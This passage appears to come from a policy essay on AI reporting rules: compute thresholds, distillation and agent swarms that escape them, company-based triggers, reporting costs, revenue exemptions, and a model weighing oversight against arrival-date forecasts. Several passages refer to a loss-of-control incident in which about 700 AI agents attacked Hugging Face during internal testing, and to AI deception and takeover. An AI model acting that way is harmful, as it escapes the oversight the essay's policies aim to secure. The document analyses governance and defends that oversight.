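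Deciding which operations to count is harder. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 8 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and another model uses 5 × 10^24 to write the practice problems. The total is 9.8 × 10^25 without the practice problems, just under the American threshold, and 1.03 × 10^26 with them, just over it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same difficulty about failed runs that a company has to restart and experimental techniques that turn out to add nothing. Different states could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to prefer the lower figure. Toner and Fist compare this to American banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 led people to split large payments into smaller ones.

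Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers, can keep a capable model well below the threshold. California's list of what to count does not mention the computing used to train the large model. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that any of the mini models reached 10^26 operations. It is unclear how much of o3-mini's ability came from distillation, but the example shows how quickly a small model can catch up. Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less computing, typically less than 1% of the amount used in the initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

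Developers can also run many copies of a model together. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but running 700 copies adds nothing to a model's training compute. A group of small models could be more dangerous than one large model that the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a risk from combining a highly capable agent that knows no secret biology with a weaker model that does. Together they might do something that neither could do alone, and a report on either would miss it.

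The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so a report due on release would have come too late to warn anyone. The quarterly summaries are supposed to cover internal use, but Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* describes the duty as applying to a developer's "frontier models". A company does not have to mention a distilled model below the threshold, even if it has thousands of copies working on its research.

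AI research by AI could speed up all these changes. Suppose a covered model designs a more efficient architecture, and the company uses that architecture to train a successor with only 3 × 10^25 operations. The successor is below the threshold, although it might be more capable than the covered model. Legislators could cover the successor because of its origin, but then they would have to decide how much of the design work people may do before the rule stops applying. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor's own successors should be covered too.

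### A fixed ability that drops below the threshold

Even without any of these techniques, developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability. The published estimates Barnett gives for this annual fall range from threefold to 60-fold. The table shows how much computing it would take in later years to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today. The tenfold rate is a middle case. The last column assumes chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. Today's model would need 100,000 of these chips.

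| Yearly fall in compute | Operations after one year | Operations after three years | Time until it falls to Europe's 10^25 threshold | Chips for a 29-day run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months | 3,700 |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^23 | 12 months | 100 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months | Less than one |

Even at the threefold rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years (10^26 ÷ 3^3). It would be missing from any register that used either the American or the European threshold. The 60-fold rate is unlikely to last three years, because it implies that somebody could then repeat today's largest training runs on a single chip in about two weeks.

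Today's model is exactly at the American threshold, so equally capable later models drop below it almost at once. For a model that takes 10^27 operations today, equally capable models would stay above the threshold for 25 months if the computation needed falls threefold each year.

The developer's obligations also depend on whether it has trained other models above the threshold. OpenAI has, so it would still have to follow its published framework, but it would not have to publish a transparency report on the cheaper model. A newcomer that had never trained a model above the threshold would have no obligations under SB 53. California's legislators could have reduced this problem, but according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), they narrowed the bill to exclude foundation models below the threshold.

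### A fixed threshold that covers too much

The same threshold can also cover too many models, because companies keep buying more computing. Belfield puts GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 operations and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, and considers a training run of 2 × 10^29 possible by 2030. That run would be 2,000 times the American threshold and 20,000 times the European one. A company using a thousandth as much computing would still exceed both thresholds.

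It would also pay much less than today's developers. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $17 million in five years. Critics of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* expected something like this, so its sponsors added a test based on the cost of training. The bill also adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation.

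Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that broad rules would divert officials from the most advanced systems, and governments already have few people who understand AI. This is a better reason to fix the problem than the paperwork burden, since the state laws ask much less of developers with low revenue. An office that receives 100 reports could easily miss the five that matter. How soon this happens depends on how many companies want to train such large models, which falling costs alone do not determine.

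### Thresholds that officials can change

Updating the threshold cannot fix both failures at once, because they require opposite corrections. To keep covering models with a given ability, officials would have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. To cover only the leading models, they would have to raise it as training runs grow, by almost fourfold a year on Belfield's projection. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^26 would be 3.7 × 10^24 under the first policy, at the threefold rate, and about 5 × 10^27 under the second, roughly 1,400 times as high.

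Officials therefore have to decide which models they want reported before they can choose a numerical threshold. Toner and Fist preferred to track whichever models are most advanced at the time, because nobody yet understands what those models can do. This suits a law meant to collect information. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as dangerous after newer models surpass it, so a government also needs some way to track older abilities as they become cheap.

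Officials have little scientific evidence to guide their choice of threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no research shows models become likely to cause a catastrophe at 10^26 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would make training illegal above a threshold, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. One of the four adds a separate limit of 10^23 for training after the initial run, a tenth of its limit on the total. A separate limit could reveal heavy reinforcement learning that a single total hides, although companies would then argue about where one stage ends and the next begins.

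California has made its rules slow to update. SB 1047 would have had a state agency revise the definition of a covered model each year by regulation, according to the California Legislature. Early versions of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered, but the legislature removed that power while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' objections. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Department of Technology will send yearly recommendations to the legislature starting in January 2027, so any change needs another bill.

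If legislators introduced that bill in January 2027 and followed SB 53's timetable, the new definition would take effect at the start of 2028. By then, at the threefold rate, the computing needed for a given ability would have fallen by two-thirds. An agency could change the number faster, but a hostile agency could also exempt nearly everybody. The European Commission can avoid the delay by designating smaller models itself.

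### Triggers based on what a model can do

A law could cover any model that is good at hacking or at helping people make biological weapons, for example, regardless of computing power. This is closer to what legislators care about, and it would treat a small distilled model the same as a large one. But a company would often have to finish training a model before anyone could tell whether the law applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that abilities are hardest to judge during training, when some of the dangers may first appear.

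Ball and Ramakrishnan also fear that a company would avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding one brought it under the law. Government testers could reduce this problem by running the tests themselves, if they had access to models nobody had yet classified as dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept a cautious rule for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities. They object to making the whole system depend on such a rule, since one purpose of reporting is to learn which abilities are dangerous.

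Toner and Fist suggest combining compute with other measures, including scores on standard tests, the cost of developing a model and the number of people who use it. A test based on user numbers would cover a cheap model once many people used it, but would miss one that a company did not release. Legislators could set a high compute threshold and add models that meet other criteria, or cover many models and let companies show that theirs should be exempt. The second approach would catch more unexpected cases, but officials would have many more exemption applications to judge.

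Duties could also apply to inference. OpenAI proposes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that governments require companies that host and run models to secure their systems. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, checking or controlling how models run, and found that major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. But none of the 20 would be adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. Cloud companies can much more easily identify the few customers renting enough chips for a large training run than sort through huge numbers of automated requests to a finished model. Monitoring those requests would also intrude on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training does not.

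### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies. In their example, the law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much this year. Financial regulation already works partly this way, because a bank's products change quickly and their safety depends on how the whole bank behaves. Drug regulators instead examine individual products, which suits a pill whose ingredients stay the same after approval.

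A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous behaviour it had found in any of its systems. Between those reports, it would also disclose major decisions, such as adopting a new kind of training that might greatly increase a system's abilities. Officials would not have to decide whether the company had made a new model or modified an old one. California has to decide this because it requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version. Company reports could also cover risks not tied to any one model, such as a spy stealing the design of a better training method or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

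This approach would handle most of the changes described above. A developer that switched from large training runs to reinforcement learning, small models or thousands of agents would probably still spend more than $1 billion, and its spending would appear in accounts that auditors already examine. But a company such as Google uses the same chips and engineers for many purposes, so people would still argue about what counts as AI research. A company might also split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such tricks would be easy to spot in an industry with so few leading firms.

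A more serious problem for Ball and Ramakrishnan is that powerful models may become cheap to train. If training costs fall as quickly as in the tenfold case, somebody could build the equivalent of today's largest model with 100 chips, at a cost far below any billion-dollar threshold. They admit they have no very good answer. They recommend protecting critical infrastructure against misuse, and warn that strict controls on who may possess powerful models would endanger personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

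Legislators could cover any company that either spends $1 billion or trains a model above the compute threshold. This would include a rich developer whose efficient methods keep it below the compute threshold, and a newcomer that crosses that threshold before spending $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heavier duties for companies that meet both its compute and its financial tests, so a developer could avoid them by training efficiently. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed California ballot measure that would create a commission to regulate companies based on their scale and their AI research in the state.

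Governor Newsom's expert panel has proposed making the rules less dependent on training compute without replacing the trigger. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for independent checks throughout training, development and deployment, and for power to cap AI systems' work on their own successors. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), companies would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. They would then have to measure some of their inference, probably the part that matters most for the arrival date. Legislators can introduce bills based on these recommendations from 7 December.

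### Which instruments would last

The transparency report is the developer reporting requirement most vulnerable to these changes because it depends on both the compute threshold and a model's release. The published framework is more durable because it describes how a whole company manages risk. Legislators could make the quarterly summaries almost as durable by extending them from frontier models to every AI system a covered company uses for important internal work.

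A register of companies would last longer than a register of models. Companies keep their names and owners for years, whereas a developer may combine, distil and retrain its models until people disagree about which ones are separate. Model identifiers would still help officials match a test result to an incident. The state could let each developer decide what counts as a separate model, provided that everything in use has an identifier and the developer records which models it came from.

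Registers of computing power depend on developers needing large clusters. Barnett warns that developers might learn to spread one training run across many sites that are each too small to monitor. Governments could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, lower the size at which monitoring begins, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Each of these measures would intrude on more people who are doing nothing dangerous. However, the growth of inference helps registers remain useful, because running hundreds of thousands of agents also takes many chips, and a list of large clusters would still show who could do it.

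Incident reporting should be easy to adapt, because a portal and trained staff can handle incidents involving any kind of model. But the legal categories are less flexible. California's categories for stolen weights, loss of control and deception apply only to frontier models. According to L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the November plan would widen disclosure to cover loss of control like that in the Hugging Face attack and shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. If legislators did this but kept the reference to frontier models, an identical attack by agents built on models below the compute threshold might still go unreported. They could instead require reports of serious incidents involving any model that a covered company develops or runs.

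Government testing depends least on how developers train their models. A tester can give the same hacking task to a huge model, a distilled one or a team of agents, and can increase the inference budget to see what changes. Particular tests become obsolete, as UK AISI found when OpenAI's models solved its hardest cyber range, but experienced staff can build new ones. Officials' legal access would also last if the law let them examine any system a covered company had built, including those it used only internally.

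Testing teams are also vulnerable to low funding and staff losses. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center has lost staff, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

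## What reporting costs and who is exempt

Bommasani and colleagues expected disclosure to be inexpensive but had no measured costs to back this up. The few official estimates mostly support that expectation, though each covers only part of the cost.

### The official estimates

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on training runs and computing clusters, and estimated in the Federal Register that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on them. If the maximum of 15 companies filed, that would be about 333 hours each. Commerce gave no wage or dollar cost and no figure for its own staff's time. The estimate also excludes safety testing, which seems fair because the rule asked only for the results of tests a company had already run.

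The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) estimates that receiving and reviewing companies' filings under SB 53 could cost the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "low millions of dollars annually", plus a one-time expense for computer systems. The yearly review of the law's definitions might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and enforcement might cost at least as much if the attorney general hired staff for it. The analysis also includes $2.5 million for planning a public computing cluster, which is unrelated to reporting. It does not estimate companies' costs.

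An earlier version of the bill would have sent incident reports to the attorney general. In August 2025 the Assembly Appropriations Committee reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and $2 million a year for this and related work, and could not do it without new funding. This is the most detailed estimate from California, but legislators later moved most of the work to Cal OES.

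These are small amounts for California. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) puts the governor's proposed budget for Cal OES at $3 billion for 2026–27, most of it for grants and disaster funding. If the AI work cost $3 million a year, it would take 0.1% of that budget.

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost about €6,000–7,000 for an average "high-risk" system worth €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants. This is Europe's best-known estimate, but it does not cover frontier models because legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later.

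Government testing costs much more than collecting reports. CAISI's $10 million annual budget is several times what California is likely to spend on SB 53, and the British institute's budget is about eight times CAISI's. Reporting may well be cheap, but some of the other three parts of visibility infrastructure may not be.

### What a company might pay

Suppose that five companies share Commerce's 5,000 hours equally, and that an hour costs $200, including overheads, because engineers and lawyers would do much of the work. Each company would spend 1,000 hours a year on reporting, at a cost of $200,000. If a company can rent chips for $2 an hour each, the 29-day run on 100,000 chips that reaches the American threshold would cost about $139 million.

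The wage, the rental price and the number of companies are assumptions. The last column shows what happens if Commerce's estimate was ten times too low.

| | Commerce's estimate | Ten times as many hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per company each year | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost at $200 an hour | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Share of $50 billion in revenue | 0.0004% | 0.004% |
| Share of $500 million in revenue | 0.04% | 0.4% |
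| Share of one $139 million training run | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Share of a small laboratory's $5 million budget | 4% | 40% |

Renting the cluster costs $200,000 an hour, so a year of reporting would cost the company as much as one hour of training. Even at ten times the estimate, reporting would cost less than half a day of training. The burden in the last column would be heavy for the small laboratory, but it could not afford a training run that large, so it would have nothing to report.

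Industry groups nevertheless objected to the burden. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, said that quarterly filing would cause significant operational problems, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for annual reports instead. Both cited the 5,000 hours. If annual filing cut the hours by three-quarters, the whole industry would save $750,000 a year at the assumed wage, but officials might learn of a training run many months later. SIIA made a better point when it asked Commerce to collect no more information than its staff could manage.

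Governments may spend more reading the reports than companies spend writing them. If Cal OES spent $3 million a year on filings from five companies, that would be $600,000 per company, three times Commerce's estimate of what each company spent on reporting. New York makes developers pay a share of its office's costs, so companies there may pay for both the writing and the reading.

### Costs that hours do not capture

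An hour of a safety researcher's time may be worth much more to a company than the wage, because the people who run the tests are best able to answer questions about dangerous capabilities, and a company may have few of them. A thousand hours is about half a working year for one person. Commerce's proposal would have given a company 30 days to answer the first questions and 14 days to complete an inadequate answer, even if its testers were busy with a release.

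The risk of fines also increases the cost of reporting. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, five times the yearly reporting cost in the example. According to the California Legislature, the state's chamber of commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a paperwork error could bring such a fine, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Legislators did not add a correction period, but they had already cut the maximum fine from $10 million and protected false statements made reasonably and in good faith. An honest company probably has little to fear, but its lawyers may still insist on checking every sentence, which takes time and tends to produce vaguer reports.

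Reporting to three states involves some duplication, but since they ask for nearly the same documents, the second and third copies should cost much less than the first. A company that follows New York's 72-hour incident deadline everywhere has less time to investigate before it files. The trade groups thought even California's 15 days might be too short to establish all the facts.

Delay could be the largest cost. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If a new model would add 1% to that, postponing it by a day would cost about $1.4 million in sales, roughly seven times the yearly reporting cost. The state laws keep the risk of delay low because a company can release a model as soon as it publishes its report, without waiting for an official to read it. Compulsory tests before release would raise that risk.

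Nobody has quantified the risk that companies' secrets will leak. Companies may redact their public documents, but the trade groups objected even to explaining the redactions. They also warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries of internal risk. A serious leak could cost a company far more than decades of paperwork, so the cost estimates are reliable only if governments pay for good security.

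### Letting one report count twice

SB 53 has a clause meant to prevent duplicate incident reporting. According to Counsel Stack, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk and has incident-reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then tell Cal OES that it will follow the federal standard instead, but failing to meet that standard violates California law.

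Federal guidance counts, so Congress would not necessarily have to pass a law. If CAISI published suitable guidance on reporting incidents, Cal OES could designate it, and a developer that chose to follow it would face Californian penalties if it then failed to comply. Cal OES would have to withdraw the designation if the federal standard became too weak.

The clause gives companies limited relief because it covers only incident reports. California would still require a developer's framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk. California could also lose information, because the federal standard does not have to require any report to the state. State officials might then learn of an incident only if federal officials told them.

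The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, has a better solution. It would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the incident reports and internal-risk summaries that companies file with the Commerce Department. A company would file once, and several governments could read the same documents. A federal law that left stricter state rules in force could copy this provision.

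### Who falls below the revenue line

In July 2025, California legislators added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups. By September they had raised it to $500 million. Frontier developers below the threshold must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model they release. They do not have to publish a framework or their risk assessments, or tell the state about risks from internal use.

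Revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, sell nothing, and spend $2 billion over three years on models it uses only internally. It would not have to produce a transparency report, because it releases no model, or summaries, because it has no revenue. It could lawfully report nothing to the state unless it had an incident that fit California's narrow categories.

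One such company is Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Investors valued it at a reported $32 billion in 2025, although it had no product on sale. The company has not said whether it has trained a model above the threshold.

The revenue threshold can also miss a fast-growing company, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

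The same trade groups were among the critics of the exemption. They argued that small developers can build risky models too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and quoted a warning from Bommasani and colleagues against thresholds based on company size. The groups had an interest in this argument, since the full duties fall on big companies, but it is correct. Anthropic supported the exemption on the grounds that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That is also true, but the exemption can still cover a small company that does develop one.

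A July 2025 version of the bill, as described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required the attorney general to alert the legislature promptly if less wealthy developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk. The final law relies instead on yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

### The tiers in the federal bill

The June 2026 draft of the federal package also used a $500 million revenue threshold (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act replaced it with three tiers. The lowest covers every frontier developer. A developer is "large" once it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over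 the same period, would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate.

The bill counts back those 36 months from the first day of each calendar month, so a fast-growing developer could not wait until the next calendar year to comply. The spending test applies however accountants classify the money, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by reclassifying its spending.

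The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the higher tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", but a company must also meet the revenue test. The bill therefore only narrows the gap. The table compares four imaginary developers, all with models above the compute threshold.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Full state duties | "Large" under the FRONTIER Act | "Large" under a $1 billion spending test alone |
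|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | $20 billion | $15 billion | Yes | Yes (and "very large") | Yes |
| Start-up with its first customers | $60 million | $1.2 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory with no product | None | $2 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Newcomer with one big model | None | $300 million | No | No | No |

Dropping the revenue test would bring in the laboratory with no product. The burden would be small, since $200,000 a year is 0.03% of the $667 million it spends each year on average. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it was meant to spare start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. But a company that spends $1 billion on AI does not need an exemption from reporting.

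The newcomer would still escape the heavier duties, even though at the assumed rental price it could pay for two training runs at the American threshold and have money left over. Congress could lower the spending threshold to cover it, but officials could not, because the bill lets them only raise the thresholds.

### Matching the duty to the developer

Legislators can exempt smaller companies from some duties and keep others. Audits and detailed frameworks can require permanent staff, which is a good reason to exempt smaller companies from them. The case for exempting anyone from reporting that a model exists is much weaker. A short confidential form giving the model's training compute, its internal uses and any dangerous test results might take 40 hours to complete. At $200 an hour, that would cost $8,000, which is trivial for anyone who can pay for a $139 million training run.

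ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, warned that tracking ownership and security could burden open-source contributors who work informally and across borders. California's definition of a developer mostly avoids this because it covers only those who themselves use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations. It therefore exempts a volunteer who makes small changes to somebody else's frontier model. But it also exempts someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model, which takes little computing and could be dangerous.

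Laws and proposals differ on whether they cover universities. New York's original bill exempted accredited universities doing academic research, while Commerce's 2024 proposal defined "company" broadly enough to include them. California's $500 million revenue threshold would not necessarily exempt them, since some universities take in far more than that each year. Hardly any university could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so these differences matter little at that threshold.

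The cost of reporting would matter for biology. President Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and the Commerce Department planned a separate survey for them. At the rental price assumed above, training such a model would cost about $139,000, which many university laboratories could afford. A $200,000 reporting bill would more than double the project's cost, and some researchers would give up or keep their models just under the threshold. If the government exempted universities to prevent this, it could miss a model that helps someone design a pathogen. A form that took 20 hours would cost $4,000, about 3% of the training cost, and officials would at least know whom to contact about the model.

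## Whether the groundwork is worth building at every arrival date

Reporting costs little compared with training a frontier model, but even a cheap system is wasted if powerful AI arrives before the system is ready or long after it has stopped working. Supporters of reporting, registration and testing capacity think it is worth building whatever the arrival date. Testing that claim requires comparing this groundwork with its alternatives at several of the dates forecasters consider plausible.

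### When forecasters expect powerful AI

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. The AI Futures Project, a research group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for its arrival (he thinks earlier and later are equally likely) from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August.

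One of its simpler calculations starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI already makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He thinks this gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make programming 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives May 2028. The starting figure is very uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 1.04 times as fast, while Anthropic's staff estimated four times in a survey. But even starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030 if the trend continues.

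The third forecaster in the group, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the real date would be later if a government or company slowed it down.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about a much more demanding milestone, artificial general intelligence. It defines this as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together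 these answers imply an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median of 2047.

AI could become dangerous long before it meets that definition. The same experts gave an average 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did. They may also be underestimating near-term progress. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had already measured Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

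*Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, notes that the average expected wait for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell within five years from about 50 years to about five. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that every group of experts it reviewed has shortened its estimates, and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

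Ord concludes that people should plan for a wide range of dates. His own median for AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a century. Even Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI early, had a wide range when Ord wrote. He gave a 28% chance that AI as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work would arrive during the current presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% after that. Arrival in one, five or 20 years is therefore worth taking seriously, though one year is near the early end of most forecasts.

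### The argument for preparing at any date

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue for measures that would help "regardless of when and how transformative AI is developed". They want governments to avoid detailed restrictions for now while collecting reports, testing models, protecting whistleblowers and hiring experts. They assume that AI as disruptive as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody can predict its dangers well, and that governments will eventually have to oversee a technology so useful to militaries. Their most important assumption is that a government needs years to recruit experts and set up secure ways to test models and share information, so if it starts only when the danger is obvious, it will probably be too late for a measured response.

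They conclude that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation, and that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted could still be worthwhile. But they accept that their policies would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled, and that an imminent danger could make real restrictions necessary.

Fist and colleagues' list of low-regret policies comes from a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The report also gives a reason for adopting them that should appeal to opponents of regulation. If a serious AI accident frightened the public, an unprepared government might do something crude, such as ban new data centres, whereas one with good information would have better choices.

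Marsh warns in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that many proposals like these look great at first glance but fail when somebody traces their effects through a detailed scenario. A simple model offers a rough way to trace those effects.

### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are assumptions chosen to show how the argument works, so nobody should read them as forecasts. Suppose a visibility system takes L years to start working. After that, each year brings a chance r that politicians repeal it and a chance o that changes in technology make it obsolete. If powerful AI arrives in year T, the chance P that the system is working is:

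P = 0, if T is less than L

P = ((1 − r) × (1 − o))^(T − L), otherwise

If L is two years and r and o are each 10%, the system has no chance of working at year 1 and is certain to work at year 2. After that, its chance of working halves about every three years, falling to 0.81^3, or 53%, by year 5 and to 2% by year 20.

If the government maintains the groundwork by updating thresholds, replacing staff who leave and defending the budget, and this cuts the total yearly loss to 3%, the chance is 91% at year 5 and 58% at year 20. Upkeep makes little difference if AI arrives in two years, but a very large one if it arrives in 20.

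A working system prevents harm only if somebody acts on what it shows. The value of building it is therefore P times the chance that the information leads to successful action times the harm avoided, minus the cost. In this example, the harm is 100 points, the chance of successful action is 30%, and the system costs 0.1 points a year. If the harm were a $100 billion disaster, the system would cost $100 million a year, slightly more than the $84 million the Institute for Progress recommends for CAISI.

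One alternative is to wait and build the same system only after a clear warning. Assume a 50% chance that the warning comes three years before arrival, and that otherwise it comes too late. The other alternative is to restrict AI now. Assume that the government gets a rule into force within a year and maintains it equally well, and that the rule has a 30% chance of targeting the right danger and preventing the harm. Assume also that the rule delays benefits from AI, a loss of two points a year until arrival.

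| Strategy | Arrival in 1 year | Arrival in 5 years | Arrival in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, with upkeep | −0.1 | 26.9 | 15.3 |
| Wait for a warning | 0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Restrict now, with upkeep | 28.0 | 16.6 | −23.2 |

For example, building now is worth 0.97^3 × 30 − 0.5 = 26.9 points if AI arrives in five years. On these assumptions, restriction is best if AI arrives in one year, and building is best if it arrives in five years or, narrowly, in 20.

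The model leaves out some benefits of building the groundwork. Testers can find ordinary security flaws years before anything catastrophic is possible, and a later government can restore a system that an earlier one abandoned. The model also treats the strategies as mutually exclusive, although one law could both require reports and restrict developers.

### What would change the ranking

If arrival is one year away, restriction is the best option only because everything else would come too late. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that restriction is realistic in that time, because the American government could make companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation". That may be true technically, but a new law would still have to get through Congress. If that took more than a year, restriction would be no better than the other two options.

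Building could also take less than two years, because CAISI, its British counterpart and the state reporting offices already exist. A two-year delay is a better assumption for a new agency than for an existing team that needs more money and staff. If a government could get a working system from these existing offices within a year, building now would be worth 29.9 points even at the earliest arrival date, slightly more than restriction.

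If arrival is five years away, the result depends mostly on whether officials act. Restriction does better if the chance that information leads to successful action is below about 19%, rather than the assumed 30%. The record of other regulators makes a figure that low quite plausible. Restriction would also do better if a rule written now had more than a 42% chance of working, which would require legislators to understand the danger fairly well already.

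If powerful AI arrives in 20 years, building now is only slightly better than waiting. Raising the chance of a three-year warning from 50% to 54% is enough to make waiting the better choice. Without upkeep, the expected benefit of building now falls from 17 points to less than one, and waiting is much better. Someone who expects powerful AI in the 2040s and doubts that governments will maintain anything for that long has a good reason to wait.

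How much warning governments would get is therefore crucial, and there are reasons to expect little. An Automated Coder would be an obvious warning, but in an example of how its proposals might work, the AI Futures Project puts only 18 months between that point and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. That is less than the two-year start-up delay. The clearest warning might also come just as the government was losing its best options. Barnett says that AI able to do AI research would make development much harder to restrain, because rules aimed at human researchers would no longer achieve much.

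A government that has been waiting for a warning could also reasonably count the attack on Hugging Face as one. In that case it should start building now, and the two strategies no longer differ.

### The political attention used up

Winter and Bullock are persuasive on financial cost, since $100 million a year is very little compared with the possible harm. Their argument is weaker on political capital. They note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and the government can't create legislative time or public interest in AI as easily as it can borrow money. If Congress passes one major AI law in the next few years and that law only requires reports, supporters of restrictions may wait a long time for another.

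If a reporting law used up enough attention to cut the chance of successful action from 30% to 20%, building now would be worth 17.8 points at five years, just ahead of restriction, and 9.6 points at 20 years, well behind waiting. If the chance fell to 15%, building would be the worst of the three options at five years. The evidence from New York and from experiments on voluntary programmes is too weak to show how large the real effect is, or even to rule out that published information would increase interest in regulation.

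People in the third camp have the opposite worry, that building the groundwork would make bad restrictions more likely. Winter and Bullock take this seriously, and answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies and that the power to collect reports leaves little room for abuse. In the model, a pointless restriction that lasted 20 years would subtract 40 points. If the groundwork had a 3% chance of causing one, building would score lower than waiting at year 20. The chance would have to be about 38% for building to be worse than doing nothing at all.

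### Low regret and the best choice

The Institute for Progress uses "low-regret" to describe a policy that a government would lose little by having tried. The groundwork is low-regret in this sense, because in the model a government loses only two points from 20 years of it.

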